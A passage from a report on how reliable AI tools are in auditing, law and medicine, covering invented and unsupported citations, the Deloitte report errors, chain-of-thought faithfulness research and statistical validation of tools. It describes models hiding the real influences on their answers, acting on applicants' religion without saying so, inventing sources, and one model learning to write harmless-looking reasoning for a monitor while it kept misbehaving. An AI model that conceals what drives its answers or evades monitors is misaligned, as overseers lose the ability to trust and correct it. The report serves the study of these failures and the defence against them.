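The largest count of invented sources comes from science, where it is relatively easy to check whether a cited work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. These came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published medical and biological articles.

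A program looked up the title of each cited work in two large databases and, if it found nothing, in Google Scholar. Some real works fail this test because of a formatting error or an obscure publisher. The researchers therefore measured how often titles failed before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess over that rate. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections added 146,932 invented references in 2025.

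This method can't show which individual references a model made up, and it assumes that language models caused the whole excess. That assumption seems reasonable, because the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. The excess was spread thinly over many papers, so rejecting a few very bad ones would not solve the problem.

The percentages are low partly because they describe finished papers, whose authors had a chance to check the references. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

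Models invent sources more often when nobody has checked their output. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers that ten AI systems had already given to a set of research questions. They treated an address as invented if the page didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of addresses were invented, depending on the system. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. Google's agent accounted for most of the agents' invented addresses, with a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's rate was 3.5%.

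Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that checks whether a web address works, and the share of broken links in their answers fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors, though most of those in a sample were live. A smaller model also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

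The risk of invented references can also depend on the length of the list. In a test on heart disease, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references when the tools gave up to ten per question. In a further test that asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh on the list. A doctor who confirms that the first few references are sound therefore can't assume that the rest are.

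Invented sources also continue to reach the courts. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The tracker counts discovered cases, so its total rises when more lawyers use AI and when more judges look for errors, and it doesn't show how often a given tool fails. Newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

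### How often a real source fails to support the claim

A working link can lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to test seven language models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of the cited sources supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one.

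These rates measure how often a doctor who follows the citations would fail to find support for a statement. They don't measure how often the statements are medically wrong, because an unsupported statement may still be true.

GPT-4o's unsupported statements also seem to cluster in the same answers. If each answer contained five statements, and each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of answers (0.7⁵) would have full support. Slightly more than half of the answers actually had full support. A reviewer who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

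Legal research tools were supposed to do better because they search databases of real cases and statutes. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) assembled 202 legal questions, 40 of them copied from existing question sets. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. They put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. A correct answer without a source counted as incomplete rather than as a hallucination, because it made no false claim about its evidence.

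The journal version of *Hallucination-Free* (2025) reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. Another person independently rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original result on 85% of them.

Many of these errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who recovers the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement as the view of the court. A lawyer can find both errors by reading the case.

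An error in a Lexis+ AI answer on abortion law was harder to catch. The answer applied the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, and linked to another case that described *Casey* and had not itself been overturned. Because the law had changed, the linked case no longer supported the answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the lawyer has to read the source and judge its authority to find them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender likewise says that both companies' AI tools often cite real cases for principles that the cases don't establish.

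Both the medical and the legal study tested models that companies have since replaced, so their percentages are not current. Up-to-date figures are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI lag behind the fast-changing tools, and that the existing ones measure different tasks. None of the studies described here tested a tool for audits or for investigating suspicious transactions. A firm that wants to know how often its own tool's citations fail will probably have to measure that itself.

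### What the sources leave out

Completeness is harder to measure, because the researcher needs a full list of what the tool should have found. For unemployment insurance, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses the US Department of Labor's annual survey of the rules in every state. The department's lawyers spend more than six months on each survey. The researchers turned the survey into 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule, and tested the survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis on them.

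Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, where always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules on the lawyers' list, but half of the rules it reported were not on the list. Lexis+ AI reported fewer false rules but found only 29% of the rules on the list. A lawyer can catch a false rule by opening the statute that the tool cites for it, but this check won't reveal a state that the tool left out.

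The test was somewhat unfair to Westlaw's tool, which accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background information. The lawyers' list was also incomplete, even though they had months to compile it. STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had developed, found self-employment programmes or laws in five states that the lawyers had missed. After the researchers corrected such omissions, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They mainly checked questions where STARA and the list disagreed, so the commercial tools might also have scored higher after a full correction.

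Clinicians seem to notice the same weakness. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, on ten common conditions. They rated 88% of its answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave it 73% for comprehensiveness. The clinicians wrote the study themselves, and the scores reflect their impressions, so the study is weak evidence for either number.

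An agent that searches in several steps may be more likely to miss contrary material, because what it finds early affects what it looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, tested this on 200 medical questions with a fixed set of 3,169 studies, each scored between −1 and 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. They changed only the order of the search results, putting either the supporting or the opposing studies first, and let two open models search for four rounds. The average score of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders, although the available evidence was identical, and a report based on either search could have had perfect citations.

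Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. The software records how likely the agent was to open each document, and the calculation gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open. The calculation also uses a prediction of what the unread documents contain. On the medical questions, the correction reduced the difference between the two orders from 0.24 to 0.15. In a test with a publicly available research agent, it removed 87% of the difference.

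The method works only if someone can specify the full set of documents in advance. This seriously limits its use for research on the open web, but matters less for an auditor with a company's contracts or an analyst with a customer's file. A bigger problem for them is that the method averages the evidence, but the bank manager's note about the insurance limit may matter more than all nine deposits, and a single refund clause can outweigh the rest of a contract.

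### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a claim even if the model never relied on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the document to produce it. A model might have learned from its training data who played the Joker in a Batman film, write down the name, then attach whichever passage looks suitable. The researchers call this post-rationalisation, and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

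Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage per sentence. In one case it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him.
2. The researchers copy four words of that answer into a passage that the model had not cited, here the plot summary of a Batman television episode.
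3. They run the question again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The control is how often the model cites the same passage without the four planted words. For a passage that the model had ignored, this is practically never, since removing the words restores the original input. The control matters more when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the planted words and 79–90% of the time with them, so the high rate with the words is not evidence that they attracted the citation.

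When Khan and Bhuyan altered a previously ignored passage, the citation moved to it in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. They used a small open model. Other developers had trained three versions of this model with rewards for correct answers, but those versions did no better, so learning to answer correctly didn't teach them to cite faithfully.

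Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation. Their conclusion that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful goes a little too far. The planted words put part of the answer into the altered passage, so the redirected citation doesn't prove that the model had ignored the article about Ledger the first time.

An auditor may not care about faithfulness if the source is good, because a contract clause supports a revenue figure regardless of how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more when the figure is wrong and the firm wants to know why. It may also affect completeness. A model that answers first and then looks for a supporting source seems less likely to report a clause that contradicts its answer, although neither study tested this.

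### Deloitte's reports for Australia and Canada

In 2025 readers found invented sources in reports that Deloitte had written for two governments. One was an assurance review for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which paid Deloitte A$440,000 to examine how the department's IT systems automatically penalise people on welfare. The department published the 237-page report in July.

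Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report credited a constitutional law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors, including references to academic papers that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Newsday, 2025). He alerted the media, and the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story in late August (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge caught the first error because he happened to know the professor's work, but Deloitte could have caught it by looking up every title before delivering the report.

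The department published a corrected version in early October. Deloitte had removed the quotation and the references to non-existent works, and disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a language model service. The firm didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, though Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought it should repay the full amount.

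In a note in the new version, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Deloitte wrote that it had corrected the faulty references, as well as errors in its summary of the *Amato* court case. It said the changes "in no way impact or affect" the report's findings and recommendations. The department also said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

This may well be true. The main evidence in a review of an IT system is presumably the system's own rules and records, and the academic references may have been only background. But if so, they made the findings look better supported than they were. Rudge said his colleagues' work had been cited unread, as "tokens of legitimacy".

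A reviewer can check Deloitte's statement by removing an invented paper and seeing which claims lose support. If a finding depended on the paper, the finding has to change. If other evidence also supports the finding, it can stand, but readers should know that it has less support than before. If no claim loses support, the paper wasn't evidence for anything, and Deloitte would have had no reason to cite it even if it were real.

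The court quotation is harder to treat as background. Rudge considered it the more serious error because the review was in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law, and court decisions help determine what the law requires. If Deloitte relied on the false quotation, it had to redo that part of the legal analysis, and readers can't tell from the note whether it did. The firm could have made this clear by listing the evidence that remained for each finding after the corrections.

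Deloitte Canada gave a similar answer about a 526-page health care report that the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had bought for nearly $1.6 million. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited made-up papers and used them to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The firm said it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations". It stood by its recommendations and said the corrections did not affect the findings. That claim is harder to accept than in the Australian case, because an estimate of cost-effectiveness needs data. If the data came from papers that don't exist, the estimate has no basis, and if they came from somewhere else, the report cited the wrong source.

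## Explanations: whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer

As well as citing sources, a tool can show the steps behind its answer, which the FRC suggests in its 2026 guidance as one way to stop auditors misreading an output. The tool might display the model's chain of thought (the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer), with references to the information considered.

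For the software contract, the chain of thought might read: "The company delivered the system in December. The customer has paid the full price. All £1.2 million therefore belongs in this year." This text is useful because it lets the senior auditor see that the model treated payment as the test and ignored the two years of support. But suppose the search system had also retrieved an email in which the company's finance director wrote that she expected to record the full £1.2 million this year. The model may have copied her figure and then written a reason to fit it, and the chain of thought could be identical.

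### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a competent reader would find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer. An evidence chain instead shows whether the sources support the claim.

| What the auditor wants to know | In the example | Where she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation plausible? | Is payment a good reason to record the revenue this year? | The accounting standards |
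| Is it faithful? | Did the payment lead the model to £1.2 million, or did the email? | Nowhere in the file |
| Does the evidence chain hold? | Did the customer pay? | The company's bank statement |

According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful explanation has to identify all the important causes of the answer and describe correctly how they relate. It doesn't have to list every calculation inside the model. The paper sets four conditions: each stated step makes a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasoning, nothing important is missing, and the reasoning is sound. Soundness seems out of place, because if a model reasoned badly, a faithful explanation would have to include the bad reasoning. The paper itself says that this condition is not strict.

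Explanations can be unfaithful partly because a model makes many calculations in parallel, while text describes one step at a time. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a remembered table of approximate sums, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one.

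### Testing explanations with hints

Researchers usually can't observe what led a model to an answer, so they add a cause that they know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it chooses B.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
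3. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it, and sets all other cases aside.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning behind each influenced answer and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

If 100 hints change 30 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, the rate is 12/30, or 40%.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early results in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of openness. Even when training led models to exploit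 hints more, they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 models from nine developers, including some from early 2026. Across 10,276 influenced answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
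|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least resemble last year's conclusions and senior colleagues' opinions, which, unlike stolen answer keys, are common in audit files.

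The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues. His hints were more explicit, his judge probably counted more responses as acknowledging the hint, and the provider may have updated the model. Two ways of judging the same transcripts gave Qwen3.5-27B scores of 68.3% and 98.9%. If a supplier advertises its tool's reasoning as "90% faithful", the buyer should ask which hints and which judge produced the number.

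Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out much of what a model does. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the auditor much, because she needs to know about the finance director's email whether the explanation that omits it is called incomplete or unfaithful.

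The test can also be too lenient, since a model that acknowledges a hint may still leave out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". A reviewer who saw only one of the two arguments might find it convincing.

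### Influences that come from a document

The model would find the finance director's email through a search, not in the auditor's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters, using 15 open-weight models (anyone can download their files), including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

The models answered questions people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. Some clues stated the views directly, while others were raw emails, notes or browsing histories from which the model had to infer them. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model's stated reasoning included a decision to tailor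 the answer to them.

All 15 models recorded this in their reasoning less often when the clue came from a tool, although the clue's text was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less often when the clue was a raw document. Systems for auditors and compliance analysts work mostly from raw documents retrieved through tools, and this combination had the lowest rates.

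A model that rarely follows such clues does little harm by not mentioning them, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often both things happen:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those that record it)

For example, if half of all answers follow the clue and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the clue without a record. In the experiment, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools, depending on the model.

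Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer didn't reliably solve the problem. The difference in unrecorded influence between clues from tools and clues in the user's message shrank in seven models but grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mostly because unrecorded influence rose for clues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

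These were questions of opinion, and a model that adopts a user's political views may still question a revenue figure from a finance director. But the difference appeared in every model, so a firm should probably expect it in its own tools until it has tested them.

### When the record holds only a summary

Many firms never receive the chain of thought. Anthropic tells developers that they see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary by default. A 2025 version of its documentation, *Extended thinking*, adds that a different model writes the summary and that the method may change. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an optional summary and an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, which a firm can store but not read. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral did provide the raw reasoning in March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

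Evidence of an influence can therefore be lost at two points. The model's reasoning may not include the finance director's email, or it may include it in one line out of two hundred that the summary omits. An inspector who has only the summary can't tell which happened. Anthropic states in its 2025 documentation that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't check this without the original reasoning. The audit trail should at least label the text as a summary.

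A model's final answer may reveal even less than its reasoning. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hints in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the questions asked only for one of four options, so the models had little reason to discuss anything else. A firm that keeps only the final answers would lose most mentions of what influenced them.

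### Judging a rationale on its merits

One reply is that a written rationale can be good or bad regardless of what produced it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the explanation against the patient's symptoms and the textbook. If it agrees with both, she has a good reason to accept the diagnosis.

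Human professionals also write up their reasons after reaching a conclusion. An experienced auditor may sense that a figure is wrong before she can say why. An inspector will judge her working paper by its evidence and arguments, not by the order in which she thought of them.

Barez and colleagues accept that people rationalise, but give three reasons to expect more of models. People's accounts can be checked against documents, whereas users often trust a chain of thought without checking it this way. Training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its stated reasoning. Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations in ways they may not examine a person's thoughts.

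These reasons are weaker in regulated analysis than elsewhere. An auditor can check a model's claims against the client's documents as she would a colleague's, and a firm that uses a provider's model normally can't examine its internal calculations. The point about training is more serious. In one experiment the researchers cite, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. People also learn what to leave out of a file note, but an inspector can question them about it later, whereas questioning the model only produces another explanation that may be unfaithful.

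There is also evidence that models can solve some hard problems only by writing out the steps, in which case the steps contribute to the answer. Barez and colleagues therefore want faithfulness assessed task by task. But necessary steps can be incomplete, and how much that matters depends on whether checking them is enough to show whether the answer is right.

### Recalculating a figure

Suppose an auditor asks a model to recalculate nine months' interest on a £600,000 loan at 5% a year. The model writes 600,000 × 0.05 × 9/12 = £22,500. The auditor checks the amount, rate and dates against the loan agreement and repeats the calculation. If the inputs and arithmetic are correct, the £22,500 is correct, even if the model copied it from the company's ledger and wrote out the calculation afterwards.

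The same check exposes a hidden influence that leads to a wrong figure. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that is asked to add a triangle's sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and given a false hint that the total is 32. The model might copy the 32 without mentioning the hint, but anyone who adds the numbers gets 30. The stated steps can also contain errors even when the answer is correct. A model might calculate the longest side as 16, then use the correct 13 in the final sum without comment. The auditor would have to correct the working before she filed it.

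The FRC recommends giving models a calculator or similar tool because they are often weak at arithmetic. This also makes the model's explanation less important, because the tool's recorded input and result show how it produced the figure.

### Ranking borrowers and diagnoses

A model's explanation of a credit decision can contain only correct facts and still omit something the decision depended on. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one characteristic. In one pair, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, without mentioning religion in either explanation. It attributed the rejection to debts that were too high for the income, and the approval to the applicant's creditworthiness, which it said outweighed the same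 debts.

Across 2,500 invented applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. Each of the seven models in the study, mostly from 2025, was influenced by a factor it rarely cited in at least one of three tasks: lending, hiring and university admissions. In lending, five models favoured women and two favoured formally written applications. A language model wrote the altered applications and may sometimes have changed more than intended, so the effects are more certain than their exact causes.

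A credit officer who checked either explanation on its merits could reasonably accept it, because high debts are a good reason to refuse a loan and a strong credit record is a good reason to grant one. The decision depends on how much weight each factor gets, and the explanations are too vague about the weights for anyone to notice that they changed with the applicant's religion.

The same could happen with the man who has chest pain. Suppose a nurse has written "probably reflux" in his notes. The software ranks acid reflux above a heart attack and gives as its reasons that the pain burns and began after a meal. Both facts are true, but if the nurse's remark determined the ranking, the doctor is reading the nurse's guess a second time and may mistake it for an independent opinion. Of 35 papers on medical AI that Barez and colleagues classified, 14 still based their methods or safety arguments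 on the assumption that the chain of thought accurately describes the model's reasoning.

The doctor could test for the nurse's influence by running the software several times with and without the remark, to see whether the heart attack moves up the list when the remark is removed. Reading the explanation more carefully won't reveal that influence. She is unlikely to have time for this test with a patient in front of her, but a hospital could run it on hundreds of old cases before it lets anyone use the software.

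## Validation: testing a tool instead of checking every output

A hospital can learn how often its diagnostic software is wrong by running it on hundreds of old cases, but this won't show whether the software is right about a particular patient with chest pain. A doctor can find that out by checking the software's answer for that patient, but will learn almost nothing about whether its next answer is right.

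Firms would like testing to replace some individual checks, because a test costs the same however many outputs the tool produces. If a tool that sorts contracts by risk gets 2% of them wrong, an auditor who reads none of the contracts can be 98% confident in any one result, but she can't tell which results are wrong. That may be enough if she uses the results only to decide which of 1,000 contracts to read, and also does other work on revenue. A patient with chest pain needs more certainty, because one wrong answer could kill him and there may be no later step to catch it.

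The FRC's two hypothetical examples differ in the same way. In the board minutes example, the auditor still reads the minutes herself, because the firm doubts that current models are consistent enough and considers her reading a more efficient way to get the confidence it needs. In the contract review example, the firm relies mostly on testing the tool.

### What a firm certifies

The FRC ties certification to a stated use, so a tool certified for board minutes must be certified separately for contracts. A firm that defines the use broadly, such as "reviewing documents", needs fewer certifications, but each takes more work for the same level of assurance.

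A firm can examine what goes into a tool, how it works and what comes out. The first two are difficult with a language model because developers rarely share their training data and the firm may not be able to see inside components it has bought. Testing the outputs therefore matters more than it does for other software. The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual cases, a deliberately varied set, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Outside assurance can help, but the firm may still need to test the tool for its own use.

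A firm cannot test in advance the prompts that auditors write during an audit, so both of the FRC's examples use prewritten prompts. When staff write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence, and the FRC thinks more extensive review may be appropriate.

Some firms first release a tool to a few teams, which often still carry out the usual procedure in full alongside it. This is more work, but it's one of the few times a firm can see what the tool misses in work for real clients.

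### The contract-review example

In the FRC's example, the tool chooses which of a company's contracts the auditor will test:

1. The tool splits each contract into passages and gives each passage an identifier.
2. A language model extracts content that may signal risk. Some signals need no judgement, such as a refund, a bonus or an unusually long contract.
3. Other signals do need judgement, for example whether software and support are separate services. The model evaluates each of these with its own prompt and cites the passages it relied on.
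4. A calculator turns the signals into a risk score, with weights that the firm's specialists have chosen.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

If the model is unsure in the second or third step, it should ask the auditor.

The FRC gives no weights, so the ones in this example are invented. A refund clause adds 4 points, services that are hard to separate add 3, and the threshold for review is 5. The £1.2 million software contract has both, so it scores 7, and the auditor reads it and finds the refund clause. If the model misses that clause, the contract scores 3 and she doesn't read it.

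The auditor doesn't check each score, only whether the results as a whole fit what she knows about the company. The FRC reasons that, because no reviewer corrects the results, the tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance in use. That is true only if the company's contracts resemble the ones in the test.

A firm can make up for a weaker tool by lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 2, the auditor would have read the software contract even without the points for the refund, but she would also have read many harmless contracts. The assurance also depends on how thoroughly she tests the selected contracts and on her other work on revenue. The firm in the example decides how much total assurance it needs and allows for what the other work provides. It then uses professional judgement and comparison with other ways of choosing a sample to decide how good the tool has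 to be, and the FRC doesn't give a figure for this.

### A risky contract with a low score

A risky contract can score low because the model missed or misjudged a clause. Even if the model made no mistake, the score can be too low because the specialists gave a signal too little weight or didn't think of it. The FRC's firm therefore tests the weights separately, using real and hypothetical combinations of signals.

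Whatever the cause, this procedure doesn't require anyone to read the contract. The FRC does expect the auditor to watch for signs, while testing the selected contracts, that the others are riskier than they look. For example, she might notice that a selected contract refers to standard terms under which every customer can return the goods. But if a single customer negotiated a refund, nothing in the other contracts will show it.

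The auditor also sees the tool's false alarms but not the risks it misses. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, of which 30 are risky, and the tool flags 27 of those plus 60 harmless ones. The auditor reads all 87 and may complain about the 60 false alarms, but the three risky contracts that the tool missed are among the 913 she doesn't read.

The tool is still far better than chance, since a random sample of 87 contracts would include fewer than three of the 30 on average. But auditors often choose their samples by risk already, so it is fairer to compare the tool's selection with theirs. An auditor can also use a random sample, unlike the tool's selection, to estimate how many errors are in the contracts she hasn't read.

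A firm could ask its auditors to read some low-scoring contracts at random, which the FRC's example doesn't include. On a single audit this would achieve little, because an auditor who read 60 of the 913 would have only an 18% chance of finding any of the three. Over 100 similar audits, though, the firm's auditors would read 6,000 low-scoring contracts and find about 20 that the tool should have selected. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the tool misses a risky contract, and perhaps to see what the missed ones have in common. A firm that has stopped checking individual results should probably do this, because otherwise its main evidence about missed contracts is the original test.

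### How many outputs to test

Suppose a firm draws 299 contracts at random, has experts read them in full, and finds no error in the tool's results. If the tool were wrong 1% of the time, each result would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of 299 right results in a row would be

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

A clean test would be even less likely with a higher error rate, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This means that a tool with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. The chance that this particular tool is good enough isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good such tools usually are.

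The calculation assumes that the experts notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, a tool that is wrong 1% of the time produces an error that they notice in only 0.6% of outputs. The firm then needs 498 clean results, because 0.994⁴⁹⁸ is about 0.05. In general, for an error rate *p* and a detection rate *d*, the number of clean results needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d), rounded up.

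| Error rate the firm wants to rule out | Checkers catch every error | Checkers catch 60% | Checkers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 99 | 199 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 498 | 998 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,992 | 9,985 |

A firm can estimate what share of errors its expert checkers catch by planting known errors among the test outputs. Otherwise, it is assuming that they catch every error, even though it introduced the test partly because it couldn't rely on people to check every output.

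The firm also has to decide the size of the test beforehand. If it allows one error, it needs 473 outputs rather than 299 to make the same claim, again assuming the checkers make no mistakes. It can't keep drawing new samples until one has no errors, because a tool with an error rate of 1% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. It also can't improve the prompts after a failed test and then reuse the same contracts, because the developers may have fixed only the errors in those contracts.

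### Clustered errors and model updates

Suppose 0.5% of all the contracts the firm audits contain a refund clause, and the tool misses every one but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is then 0.5%, and a test of 299 randomly chosen contracts has a 22% chance of finding no errors. If that happens, the firm will correctly conclude that the error rate is below 1%. But if one client's contracts all contain a refund clause, the tool will be wrong about every contract in that audit.

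To avoid this, the firm has to test refund contracts as a separate group, and it needs 299 of them to make the 1% claim. If it divides 300 contracts equally among ten types, 30 results without an error for one type rule out only error rates of about 10% or more for that type. The firm in the FRC's example tests contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and with each of the risk signals. These tests should reveal a tool that usually misses refunds, but not one that misses them 3% of the time.

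The contracts also have to be reasonably independent of each other. If all 299 use the same template, testing them is closer to repeating one test 299 times.

A passed test applies only to the version the firm tested. A new model may be better on average but worse at finding refunds, and the firm can't rule that out from the old results. The FRC's reasons to recertify a tool include a materially different use, problems in practice, changes to standards or policies, the passage of time, and updates that materially alter the tool's performance. But the firm may not know whether an update has altered performance until it tests the new version.

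A quick first step is to run the old test contracts through both versions and read only those whose scores have changed. This would show whether the new model has stopped finding refunds, provided the old test included some. It wouldn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so if many scores change, the firm needs a new sample.

### What the AI Airlock found

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers test AI products with the regulator. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test of SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions by retrieving passages from National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) clinical guidelines and a standard drug reference. Doctors answered questions using either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o,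 a general model from 2024, without knowing which one they were using. Evaluators checked the outputs by hand.

| Test | Tool | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
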